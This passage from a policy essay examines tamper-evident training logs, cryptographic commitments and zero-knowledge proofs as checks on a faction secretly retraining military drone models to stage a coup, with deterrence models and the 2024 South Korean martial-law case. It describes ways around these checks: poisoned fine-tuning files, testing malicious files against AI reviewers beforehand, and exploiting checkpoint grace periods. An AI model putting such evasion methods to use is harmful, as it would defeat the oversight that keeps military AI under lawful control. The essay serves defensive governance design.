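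The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", as quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* The worry is reasonable for new reports and would also apply to a summary of a training log, since an enemy could combine dates, unit names and test scores. It is much weaker for reports that had been public for years, because foreign intelligence services presumably have copies. Many of the files were still online at their old addresses in August, and POGO reposted them.

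Federal law requires an unclassified version of each annual report, as Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross reminded Hegseth in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). POGO cites a second law that requires the department to post reports to Congress online. Despite both laws, the reports did not stay on the site. The same summer, the department blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter by declaring that it contained "Controlled Unclassified Information", which the government restricts but does not classify.

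The preference for privacy among top officials predates this dispute. In January 2019 President Trump said that reports by the Defense Department's inspector general should be "locked up" because the enemy reads them, though the Federation of American Scientists saw no sign at the time that publication policy had changed. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 outside experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish as much as its predecessor had.

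The list of military AI projects is secret. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that intelligence bodies within the department may also classify their AI spending. An outsider requesting a training log might not know which models exist.

### Ashley Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025; excerpted in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*) that AI adds a second layer of opacity to official secrecy. The public cannot see into classified programmes, so it relies on people such as legislators, judges and government lawyers to check them. If a programme runs on a model whose reasoning nobody can follow, then even with access these people cannot see how the model reached its decisions.

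According to Deeks, a government lawyer who has to approve an operation may be unable to find out what data a contractor used or whether the government collected it legally. She adds that engineers gain influence over legal questions because they decide what the model should favour, often without legal training. Congress has struggled to understand complicated programmes even when it had access to them, and Deeks thinks it was badly undereducated about AI until at least mid-2023. When something goes wrong, secrecy already hides which agency acted, and the long chain of developers makes it even harder to decide who is responsible, a result she calls "double unaccountability".

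A change record would deal with part of this problem, because the lawyer could trace the data and an investigator could find the engineer who wrote a grading rule. But the record would itself be classified, so it would help only people who already had access to the classified material.

Deeks's argument is strongest on how a model makes a particular decision, which even a complete training history may not explain. It is weaker as a comparison with human institutions, because investigators can test a model in ways they can't test an officer who is lying about his reasons. They can copy the model, rerun it on the same order and retrain it without a suspect file, as in the drone case.

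### Showing part of a record

The department could release information in four ways, each to a different audience.

1. It publishes a signed checkpoint. Outsiders can later detect rewriting but cannot read any entry.
2. It shows full entries to readers with clearances, who use the public checkpoint to confirm that they have the same entries as everyone else.
3. It shows selected fields to readers without clearances.
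4. It proves that the entries have some property, such as two approvals for every release, without showing them.

The software has to hash each field separately so that the department can reveal some fields without revealing others. It then hashes those results together to make the entry's own hash. A reader receives the fields she may see and only the hashes of the rest. She hashes her fields, hashes the results together with the other hashes, and checks that the final hash matches the entry's hash in the log. The department might disclose entry 7 of the drone log as follows.

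| Field in entry 7 | Public | Committee members | Cleared auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of entry: release approval | Value | Value | Value |
| Number of approvers | Value | Value | Value |
| Date | Hash only | Value | Value |
| Names of approvers | Hash only | Value | Value |
| Stated reason | Hash only | Value | Value |
| Test results | Hash only | Hash only | Value |

A plain hash would not hide these fields well. The score in entry 5 is a whole number from 0 to 100, so a stranger could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. She could find an approver's name by hashing the names of all two million or so members of the US armed forces, which would take a laptop a few seconds. Such fields have low entropy, meaning that they have few plausible values. Whole entries have the same problem, because an inclusion proof gives the reader the hash of a neighbouring entry, whose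 contents she might be able to guess.

To keep a stranger from guessing a field from its hash, the operator can add a long random value before hashing. The result is called a commitment, c = H(m ‖ ω), where H is the hash function, m is the field and ω is, for example, a random string of 256 bits. A stranger would also have to guess ω, which is hopeless with 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. To open the commitment later, the operator reveals m and ω, and anyone can recompute c. The software needs a fresh ω for every field, since otherwise two tests with the same score would have the same commitment. The department also has to keep every ω, because an official could make a field impossible to verify by destroying its ω.

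The hash version hides its content only from an attacker with limited computing power. A Pedersen commitment hides its content even from an attacker with unlimited power. The commitment to a message m is c = gᵐhʳ, where g and h are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical group and r is random. For every possible m, some r gives the same c, so c reveals nothing about m. But anyone who found the number x for which h = gˣ could open an old commitment as a different message m′ by using r′ = r + (m − m′)/x. A large quantum computer could calculate x. For a log that must resist forgery for decades, the hash version is probably the better choice.

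### Proving that two people approved

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover must always be able to convince the reader, and a dishonest one must not be able to prove a false statement with any practical effort.

For the release of the drone weights, the public inputs would be the commitment to the release entry and a fingerprint of the list of authorised approvers. The secret inputs would be the entry, its random value and the approvers' signatures. The proof would establish that:

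- the secret entry matches the public commitment
- it contains two valid signatures approving the same weights
- the signing keys are different and both are on the approved list

The department would post one proof for each release. If the log publicly marked which entries were releases, anyone could count the proofs and notice a missing one. The proofs would not reveal a release that nobody logged. They would also depend on an honest list of approvers, since an official who controlled the list could give one person two keys.

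### A worked design for secret court orders

The closest detailed design is for sealed US court orders. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) studies orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. Judges often seal these orders, and many temporary seals become permanent because the courts forget about them. Judge Stephen Smith had proposed attaching a public cover sheet to each sealed order, and Goldwasser and Park, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, had proposed using cryptography to hold secret legal processes to account. Frankle and colleagues built a system for the court orders and measured its performance.

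1. A judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it on a public, append-only ledger, along with the date the seal expires.
2. The police agency posts a commitment to its request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. It supplies the data and posts its own commitment, with a proof that the data stayed within the order.
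4. When the seal expires, members of the public can ask the court to open the commitment, and can check that the document is the original.

The researchers assumed that agencies and companies might cheat but courts would follow the procedure. They had in mind a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 for forging judges' signatures so she could listen in on someone she was romantically interested in. Under their system, a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge.

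The computing requirements were measured on a computer with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory, for messages of up to 1,232 bytes. Each proof was 287 bytes long, regardless of what it proved.

| What the proof shows | Size of the key needed to check it | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| The prover can open this commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments hold the same content | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
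| This commitment matches one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
| This commitment matches one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

The last two statements are useful when a direct link would reveal too much, such as which judge approved a request. Making a proof took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the key for making one took up hundreds of megabytes. At two minutes each, proofs for 4,500 military updates a year would take one such machine about 150 hours. Checking signatures inside the proof would add time, though proof software has improved since 2018. An approval entry would fit within the tested message size because it refers to training files by hash. Proving something about the text of a 25-megabyte training file would involve about 20,000 times as much data as the longest message tested.

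Anyone who keeps the secret random numbers used to generate the keys for making and checking proofs could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose that several institutions generate the keys together, which is safe as long as at least one destroys its share. For a military log, GAO and a court should take part, because a department that made the keys alone could forge proof of two approvals.

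### Totals without the individual figures

The system designed by Frankle and colleagues also lets judges publish totals without telling one another their own figures. Three armed services could use the same method to count the releases that followed a failed test. Suppose the Army has 7, the Navy 3 and the Air Force 5. Each service splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, then sends one part each to the inspector general, GAO and a court.

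| Service | Inspector general | GAO | Court | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 41 | −90 | 56 | 7 |
| Navy | 18 | 22 | −37 | 3 |
| Air Force | 30 | −11 | −14 | 5 |
| Total | 89 | −79 | 5 | 15 |

Each body announces only its own column total, and the three totals add up to 15. No single body can work out the Army's figure from the part it received. Real systems use very large random numbers. The services could still lie about their figures.

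In the researchers' design, hundreds of judges each split their figures among the 12 federal circuit courts, which then did the calculation. The courts added up the figures of 1,000 judges in less than 20 seconds. When all the judges took part equally in the calculation, adding up the figures of only 300 took almost eight minutes. Counting how many judges had exceeded a threshold took tens of minutes for large groups, which is still practical for a report published once or twice a year.

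### What timing and volume reveal

Commitments hide an entry's contents but not its existence. Frankle and colleagues give the example of a criminal gang in a quiet district that might change its behaviour on learning that the local judge had approved any surveillance. Commitments to training changes would reveal a burst of activity, just as published checkpoints would. Links between entries could show that one unit's model descends from another's. A proof also reveals the length of the hidden message unless the software pads every message to the same length.

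Frankle and colleagues suggest that a larger body could post on behalf of individual judges. Alternatively, judges could use group signatures, which show that some member of a group signed but not which one. The Defense Department could post under a single name for all its units and add blank entries on a fixed schedule, as with checkpoints. The department would need to take similar care with statistics, because a weekly count of failed tests would reveal much more about a particular exercise than a yearly count. Each of these measures would make it harder for outsiders to notice an unusual burst of training, so cleared overseers would need the real dates.

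### What a cleared reader still has to judge

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot ensure that a log matches real events. Their design encourages honesty because agencies, companies and courts see one another's actions and can report them. If an agency and a company colluded, the design would rely on a judge to notice the missing entries when the data was used as evidence in court. In an armed force, the people who approve, train and load a model may all answer to one commander, and a drone update would probably never come before a judge.

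Even with honest logging, the proofs would cover only the rules that somebody thought to write down. Two authorised people approved the release of weights e913, so it would pass the proof. The proof would not reveal the replaced test questions or what the contractor's file taught the drones. The department could prove that an agreed AI reviewer had found nothing in the file, without showing the file. However, AI reviewers still miss many malicious changes, and a faction could test its files against the reviewer in advance.

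Somebody with a clearance has to open the file and decide whether it belongs in an update about radio contact. That person also needs a secure room to work in and access to the test data. After Hegseth cut the testing office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, GAO found that the remaining staff had limited access to secure rooms for classified work, as Warren and Norcross noted in their letter. The staff also lost access to centralised test data for about two months because the contractor managing it had lost its contract.

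A law creating the change record could establish need-to-know in advance for a fixed number of GAO positions. It could also give the people in those positions their own secure room, a copy of the files and a computer able to run the models.

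## Whether later detection deters a faction

An auditor with a clearance, a secure room and a copy of file c41e may well work out what the contractor's examples taught the drones. By then, the drones will have been operating with that training for two years. If the headquarters office had used its order format to seize power during that time, the auditor might have lost her job, and there might be no lawful government to receive her report.

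The main objection to a change record is that it looks useless as a deterrent whether a coup succeeds or fails. Detection deters a crime when the police and courts will still be there to punish it. A faction that takes over a state with an automated force will choose the next attorney general, judges and inspector general. It will also own the record, and nobody will dare to use the record against it. If the coup fails, prosecutors will have witnesses and television footage, and will hardly need training data to convict anyone.

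Public opposition can sometimes push a faction to give up power even after a successful coup. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a military coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power to a more democratic government because so much of society had turned against them. But he expects powerful AI to weaken that pressure, since rulers could use it to replace people who stop cooperating.

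### The gap between training and use

The training record has to expose the retraining before the coup. The faction must retrain the AI force before using it, and until then the lawful government still controls the courts, the budget and most of the weapons. If someone spots the change during that period and tells officials with the power to act, those officials can withdraw the weights and arrest the plotters.

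The contractor's file gave investigators two years. Most plots would need some time between releasing the altered weights and attempting a takeover, because every drone has to load them and some are out of contact for weeks. A careful faction would also want to test whether the drones obeyed, and might have to wait for a crisis that made a takeover look plausible. But a faction that had rehearsed on a private copy could load the altered weights the night before the takeover.

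Forethought suggests that safeguards might keep leaders from even considering seizing power, since they may think of it only when they see a clear opportunity. This is plausible but very hard to test, because a plot that nobody started leaves no evidence.

### A worked example

Let λ be the rate at which overseers find a hidden change, so that λ = 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance each month. If t months pass between the training change and the use of the force, the chance that someone finds the change in time is

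d = 1 − e^(−λt)

Detection helps only if the people told about the plot can stop it. If d is the chance of detection and a is the chance that they can then stop the plot, the plot fails because of the record with probability D = a·d. Ignoring everything else that could go wrong, the faction succeeds with probability S = 1 − D.

The faction succeeds with probability S and gains V, or overseers stop it and it loses L. It gains on average from an attempt when S·V > (1 − S)·L, or S > L/(V + L). With V = 10 and L = 5, the threshold is 5/15 ≈ 0.33. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real plot. In the table, λ is always 0.1.

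| Situation | Gap in months | d | a | Share of bad changes that get past approval | S | Does an attempt pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those told can always stop the plot | 12 | 0.70 | 1 | All | 0.30 | No |
| Those told sometimes fail | 12 | 0.70 | 0.8 | All | 0.44 | Yes |
| An honest second approver checks changes | 12 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.09 | No |
| The approvers collude | 12 | 0.70 | 0.8 | All | 0.44 | Yes |
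| The faction moves quickly | 2 | 0.18 | 0.8 | All | 0.85 | Yes |

The result depends heavily on a. Even if the record exposed every plot, S would still be 1 − a, so with these stakes no record can deter the faction when a is below two-thirds. Below that threshold, money spent on better auditors is wasted, and the government should instead spend it on making sure that somebody can act on what they find. The gap matters almost as much. If a = 1, the faction has to risk detection for about 11 months before an attempt stops being worthwhile, and if a = 0.8, for about 18 months.

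The figure of 0.09 for dual control assumes that a refusal exposes the plot and that the faction then loses L. If the faction loses nothing when it is refused, each try is worth 0.2 × (0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 5), or about 0.3, and the faction should keep trying with a new file name until someone signs. The log would record the refusals, but someone would have to read it to notice the repeated attempts.

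The formula also assumes that the chance of finding a change in any given month stays the same however long it has gone unnoticed. Reviewers probably find a bad file quickly or not at all, because a reviewer who passed it once will pass it again for the same reasons. If half of all malicious files look innocent to every reviewer, d can never rise above 0.5 and S can never fall below 0.5. Rereading old files with each new generation of reviewing software would help, and a faction would have to consider the risk of detection by tools that do not exist yet.

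The members of a faction also have different stakes. The contractor's engineer might gain only 2 from a coup and lose 5 if it failed, so his threshold is 5/7, or 0.71. At S = 0.44 he would stay out even though his leader would go ahead. The leader could change the engineer's mind by promising a pardon, which a US president can grant for federal crimes. If that cut the engineer's loss to 1, his threshold would drop to 0.33 and he would join. The engineer might also not know what his file was for, and then the calculation would not apply to him.

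For a leader who values power at 100, the threshold is under 0.05, and no realistic record will deter that person. The record would still be useful, because with a = 0.8 and a year's gap, the overseers stop the leader's plot 56% of the time.

### Evidence from audits and policing

The best evidence that audits deter people comes from research on local corruption. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. The organisers told randomly chosen villages in advance that government auditors would definitely check their project, which normally had about a 4% chance of being audited. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their true cost. The guaranteed audits cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Some theft continued, and officials' relatives got more of the project jobs in the audited villages,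 a practice auditors were less likely to object to.

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found about 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before. Legal action against officials was also about 20% more likely there. They attribute most of the drop in corruption to officials' fear of legal action and little of it to fear of voters.

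Both effects are real but modest, and they come from settings where nobody doubted that the auditors' government would outlast the thieves. In the calculation, a was reasonably high and V was small, which is the easy case for deterrence. The use of relatives in Indonesia also points to a risk of substitution. If auditors read data files closely, a faction will look for a route they read less closely, such as a drone's standing instructions.

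Daniel Nagin's review of research on crime and punishment, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. The formula treats certainty and severity more evenly. Doubling L from 5 to 10 raises the threshold from 0.33 to 0.5, which would be enough to deter a faction facing S = 0.44. If Nagin is right, lawmakers should not count on that effect. Penalties for a coup are also already close to the maximum, so there is little room to increase them. Most of this research concerns ordinary offenders, though, and people who spend months planning a coup may weigh a long sentence more carefully than a car thief does.

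### How often to look

Since the 1960s, when Melvin Dresher and others analysed arms control agreements, mathematicians have studied how often an inspector should check. In the simplest version, an overseer reviews each update with probability p and always recognises a bad one. The faction is indifferent between cheating and behaving when (1 − p)·V = p·L, so p = V/(V + L). With the same stakes as before, p is two-thirds.

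If reviewing an update costs c and missing a malicious one does harm H, the overseer is indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing when the faction cheats in a share c/H of cases. With c = 1 and H = 100, that share is 1%. Doubling the penalty L does not change it, but lets the overseer review half of updates instead of two-thirds. Michael Maschler pointed out in 1966 that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a rate in advance. Under the original penalty, if GAO had to review slightly more than two-thirds of updates whatever happened, the faction would do better not to cheat. A law could fix the rate so that it did not fall when budgets were tight or after a quiet year.

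The best AI agent in Egler and colleagues' tests caught 56% of malicious fine-tuning jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, so even reviewing every update would fall short of two-thirds. Two such agents whose mistakes were independent would together catch about 81%, which is enough if a is above about 0.83.

### What plotters need on the day

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives another reason to care about early detection. If a coup depends on each unit believing that the others have joined, a warning can break that belief. In Davidson's retelling of the book on the AXRP podcast, plotters commonly gather the senior commanders and announce that all of them have agreed to the coup. Some gave vague answers and others were never asked, but when nobody objects, each takes the others' silence as support.

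A warning about the drones' weights could disrupt such a meeting, provided that everyone there had received it and knew that the others had. An alert sent at the same hour to every service chief, both parties' committee leaders and GAO, with the recipients listed at the top, might do this, but a private alert to one inspector general would not.

Automation weakens this protection because drones, unlike soldiers, do not consider whether others are objecting before they obey. But Davidson's scenario, in which a tenth of the force is secretly loyal to a faction, still depends on the other nine-tenths doing nothing, and a warning could lead the people who control them to act.

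A faction could also exploit a tampering alarm. It might tamper with a rival service's log, announce that the rival's drones were compromised, and take command of them "for safety". The rules should therefore permit freezing updates or grounding a unit in response to an alarm, but never transferring command of the unit.

### South Korea, December 2024

The most recent test of these ideas in a rich democracy came on the night of 3 December 2024, when South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. Lawmakers broke through a blockade of armed soldiers and police at the National Assembly and voted to repeal it (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The German broadcaster DW reported that martial law lasted six hours and that members of Yoon's own party voted to end it. People on the spot stopped him, and records played no part.

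Records mattered afterwards. Yoon and others had used encrypted phones that relied on a server at the Presidential Security Service, which guards the president. On 6 December somebody remotely wiped the user data of Yoon, a deputy director of the intelligence service and the Seoul police chief, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*. An investigator compared it to a factory reset. Police had a search warrant for the server but could not carry it out, so on 23 December they asked the president's office and the security service in writing not to delete anything, The Asia Business Daily reported. Police also accused the security service's deputy chief of telling the server's manager to delete records just before they returned to arrest Yoon, according to Financial News (2025).

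The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Police began forensic work on the server on 30 April and by 22 May had recovered most of the records, which the system had been deleting automatically every two days (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Secure Encrypted Phone Server Records Related to 'Yoon Arrest Prevention'*). On 29 May they obtained all the call records since March 2024, more than five months after their letter. The timing supports the objection, because the suspect's own guards held the evidence and investigators got it only after he lost power. Outside witnesses with daily checkpoints could have exposed the deletions within a day or so.

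Yoon seems to have known that the phones left a trail. In October 2025 he told a court that when he received his phone, he asked the head of the Security Service how it managed call logs, and was told that the service deleted them when the administration changed. He also disputed the two-day deletion (The Asia Business Daily). He had reasons to present himself as open about the logs. But if his account is accurate, knowing that a log existed did not deter him, though he may have expected the service to delete it before a successor could read it.

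Prosecutors told the court in May 2025 that the call records were essential to proving the charges against Yoon, according to The Asia Business Daily. The clearest public example of the records' use is the trial of Park Jong-jun, the former head of the Security Service, over the deletions of 6 December. A court acquitted Park in May 2026, ruling that he had followed the security manual (Financial News (2026)). *'비화폰 증거인멸' 박종준 전 경호처장 2심서 징역 1년* (Lee (2026)) reported that the Seoul High Court reversed the acquittal in October and jailed him for a year. The High Court found that the Seoul police chief had used one of the service's phones to speak to Yoon and the defence minister around the time of the declaration, and that a manager had warned Park, after a staff test, that the procedure would erase data.

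The first court acquitted Park because deleting a compromised account is ordinary security practice, but the second convicted Park of destroying evidence for the same deletion. A military that wiped its training files would offer the same excuse. A retention rule written in advance would let a judge check whether the deletion was allowed.

Call logs also don't record what people said. In September 2026, lawyers in Yoon's appeal were still arguing over whether people in a general's car had overheard Yoon's call on a military secure phone (Lee 2026, *尹 비화폰 통화내용 검증 공방*). A change record would also omit spoken orders.

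The trials are not over. *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (Hong, 2026) reviewed them on the second anniversary, and an appeals court ruled in another case the next day. As of 4 December 2026, the main cases stood as follows.

| Defendant and charge | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon, leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due 26 January 2027. Prosecutors want the death penalty |
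| Yoon, bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years | Final since July 2026 |
| Yoon, sending drones into North Korea | 23 years, reduced from 30 | Appeals court ruling of 4 December 2026 |
| Yoon, perjury | Acquitted | Final since 26 November 2026 |
| Former prime minister Han Duck-soo, taking part in the insurrection | Supreme Court overturned a 15-year sentence | Back at the Seoul High Court |
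| Park Jong-jun, destroying phone evidence | One year, after an acquittal | Appeals court ruling of October 2026 |

The judge who imposed the life sentence cited evidence that troops had orders to blockade the assembly and detain politicians, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). It is unclear how much the phone records contributed to that verdict.

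According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), Yoon approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. The court also sentenced his defence minister to 23 years and the head of military counterintelligence to ten. North Korea had complained publicly about drones over Pyongyang that October, weeks before the declaration of martial law, but the South Korean military would not confirm the flights. Legislators therefore had a sign of the plot in time, but they had no proof of who had ordered the flights or why, and they could not get it from the people responsible.

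### When the faction controls the overseers

If the president or the Defense Secretary belongs to the faction, *a* may be very low. The president can dismiss an inspector general, and the Secretary can stop some of that office's audits. Davidson thinks such a faction is the more likely danger in an established democracy. In his AXRP interview he said that military coups are very rare there, while heads of state have gradually removed the checks on their power in countries such as Venezuela and Hungary.

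A slow takeover gives auditors more time to find a change, but the people they would report to lose power as they search. If a starts at 0.8 and decays at a rate μ, the chance of stopping the plot becomes

D = 0.8 · λ/(λ + μ) · (1 − e^(−(λ+μ)t))

If a halves every year, μ is about 0.058 a month. After 12 months S is 0.57, compared with 0.44 when a stays constant. S never falls below 0.49, however long the gap, so with the original stakes the faction always tries. Early detection matters much more than late detection here. A reviewer who reads new entries the same week is therefore more useful than one who searches the archive.

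Sending warnings to several bodies also helps. If four recipients each had a 40% chance of stopping the plot, and their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. The chances would not be fully independent, because two recipients might answer to the same party and all four might be afraid. Forethought argues that a leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as oversight by other branches of government, and that others are harder to remove if they cause little inconvenience and their supporters have argued for them well. It also thinks that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse them. That favours passing a law early, before a president has a specific reason to oppose it.

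### A log that nobody reads

A log that is rarely read could be worse than no log. Suppose a busy overseer opens so few entries that λ is 0.01, while commanders relax because "everything is logged". With a 12-month gap and a = 0.8, the faction has a 91% chance of success once a change is approved. If the second approver still stops four changes in five, S is 0.18 and an attempt isn't worthwhile. If the approver starts to trust the log and stops only three in five, S rises to 0.36, just over the threshold, so the log has made a coup attempt worthwhile.

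Each year, the overseer should publish how many entries staff opened, how long the oldest alert waited for review, and how many of the fake entries planted as tests the reviewers caught. If they caught only one in ten, the legislature would know not to loosen other safeguards. A faction would see the same figure, so the overseer might publish only a range or give the exact number to committee members in private.

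### Urgent updates

Engineers who fear an investigation may delay a fix that soldiers need. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2017), a study of public purchasing in Chile, supports this worry. It found that audits pushed officials away from competitive auctions, which had more steps an auditor could fault, and towards direct contracts. A unit might similarly avoid fine-tuning, which leaves many entries in the record, and alter a drone's standing instructions instead.

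Whether later detection deters a faction depends largely on what auditors punish. If they penalise every missing signature, engineers will put protecting themselves ahead of protecting the drones. In US aviation, pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a safety system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar rule would suit training changes, protecting engineers who log a mistake but not those who hide one. The protection should cover a bad update made in good faith and logged in a hurry.

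### When checkpoints stop

A late checkpoint is a useful warning only if somebody acts on it, so the rules need to specify who is told when a checkpoint is missing and what happens next.

The law could make the consequences of missed checkpoints automatic. After one missed checkpoint, the witness would ask the operator for an explanation. After three days, software at each witness would notify both parties' committee leaders and GAO without waiting for anyone's permission. After a week, the unit could not load new weights until the witnesses had checked a consistency proof from the last checkpoint they held. None of these steps would require a finding of bad intent, so nobody would have to accuse a general of treason over what might be an equipment failure.

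If printer failures made 100 units each miss one day in 200, a witness would see a missing checkpoint about every other day. Almost none of these gaps would last three days if the faults were independent, but storms, deployments and network failures last longer and hit many units at once. A faction could wait for such an outage, or cause one, and use the three-day grace period. Shortening the grace period would produce more false alarms, and after enough of them people would stop responding. A unit that expects to lose contact should announce it in advance and supply the missing checkpoints when it returns.

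An alarm that goes off when the log stops is of little use against a faction that stops the log an hour before it acts. It helps against a faction that needs weeks to retrain a model and distribute the weights, because that faction must either falsify the log for all that time or stop it and set off the alarm.

### Refusing unlogged models

The companion rule forbids loading weights that have no entry in the log. The drone's software can enforce this, but making it law would also help the people ordered to load the weights. A maintenance sergeant cannot judge training data, but she can see that weights have no entry. If a statute forbids loading them, an order to do so is unlawful on its face, and she can refuse it without knowing anything about AI.

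The rule also gives the faction a reason to record its change in the log, where reviewers might find it. Otherwise, it would have to recruit everyone who would notice the missing entry before the change could reach the drones.

A waiting period would go further by setting a minimum for t. If routine updates had to sit in the log for 30 days before more than a small share of the force could load them, a faction could not use one to retrain the drones the night before a coup. That share should be well under a tenth, given Davidson's estimate of what a coup might need. Thirty days is still short. With a = 0.8, deterring the faction within a month would take a λ of about 1.8, meaning reviewers would have to find 83% of bad changes in that time. The better AI reviewers might manage this together, but a human reading at random would not.

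Soldiers under fire cannot wait 30 days for a fix to a jammed radio, so updates need an emergency route. A commander could sign for an update and load it at once. The signature would alert the overseers, and the update would expire after 14 days unless an outside reviewer had read the files. If 2% of the 4,500 updates a year went this way, reviewers would have about 90 to read in full, fewer than two a week. A commander could abuse this route by renewing the emergency every two weeks with a slightly different file. To prevent that, the law could count any update to the same model within 60 days as a renewal and require consent from a second body, such as a judge or the senior members of both parties on a committee.

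The drone's loading software needs the same waiting period and witnesses, or a faction will start by rewriting it.
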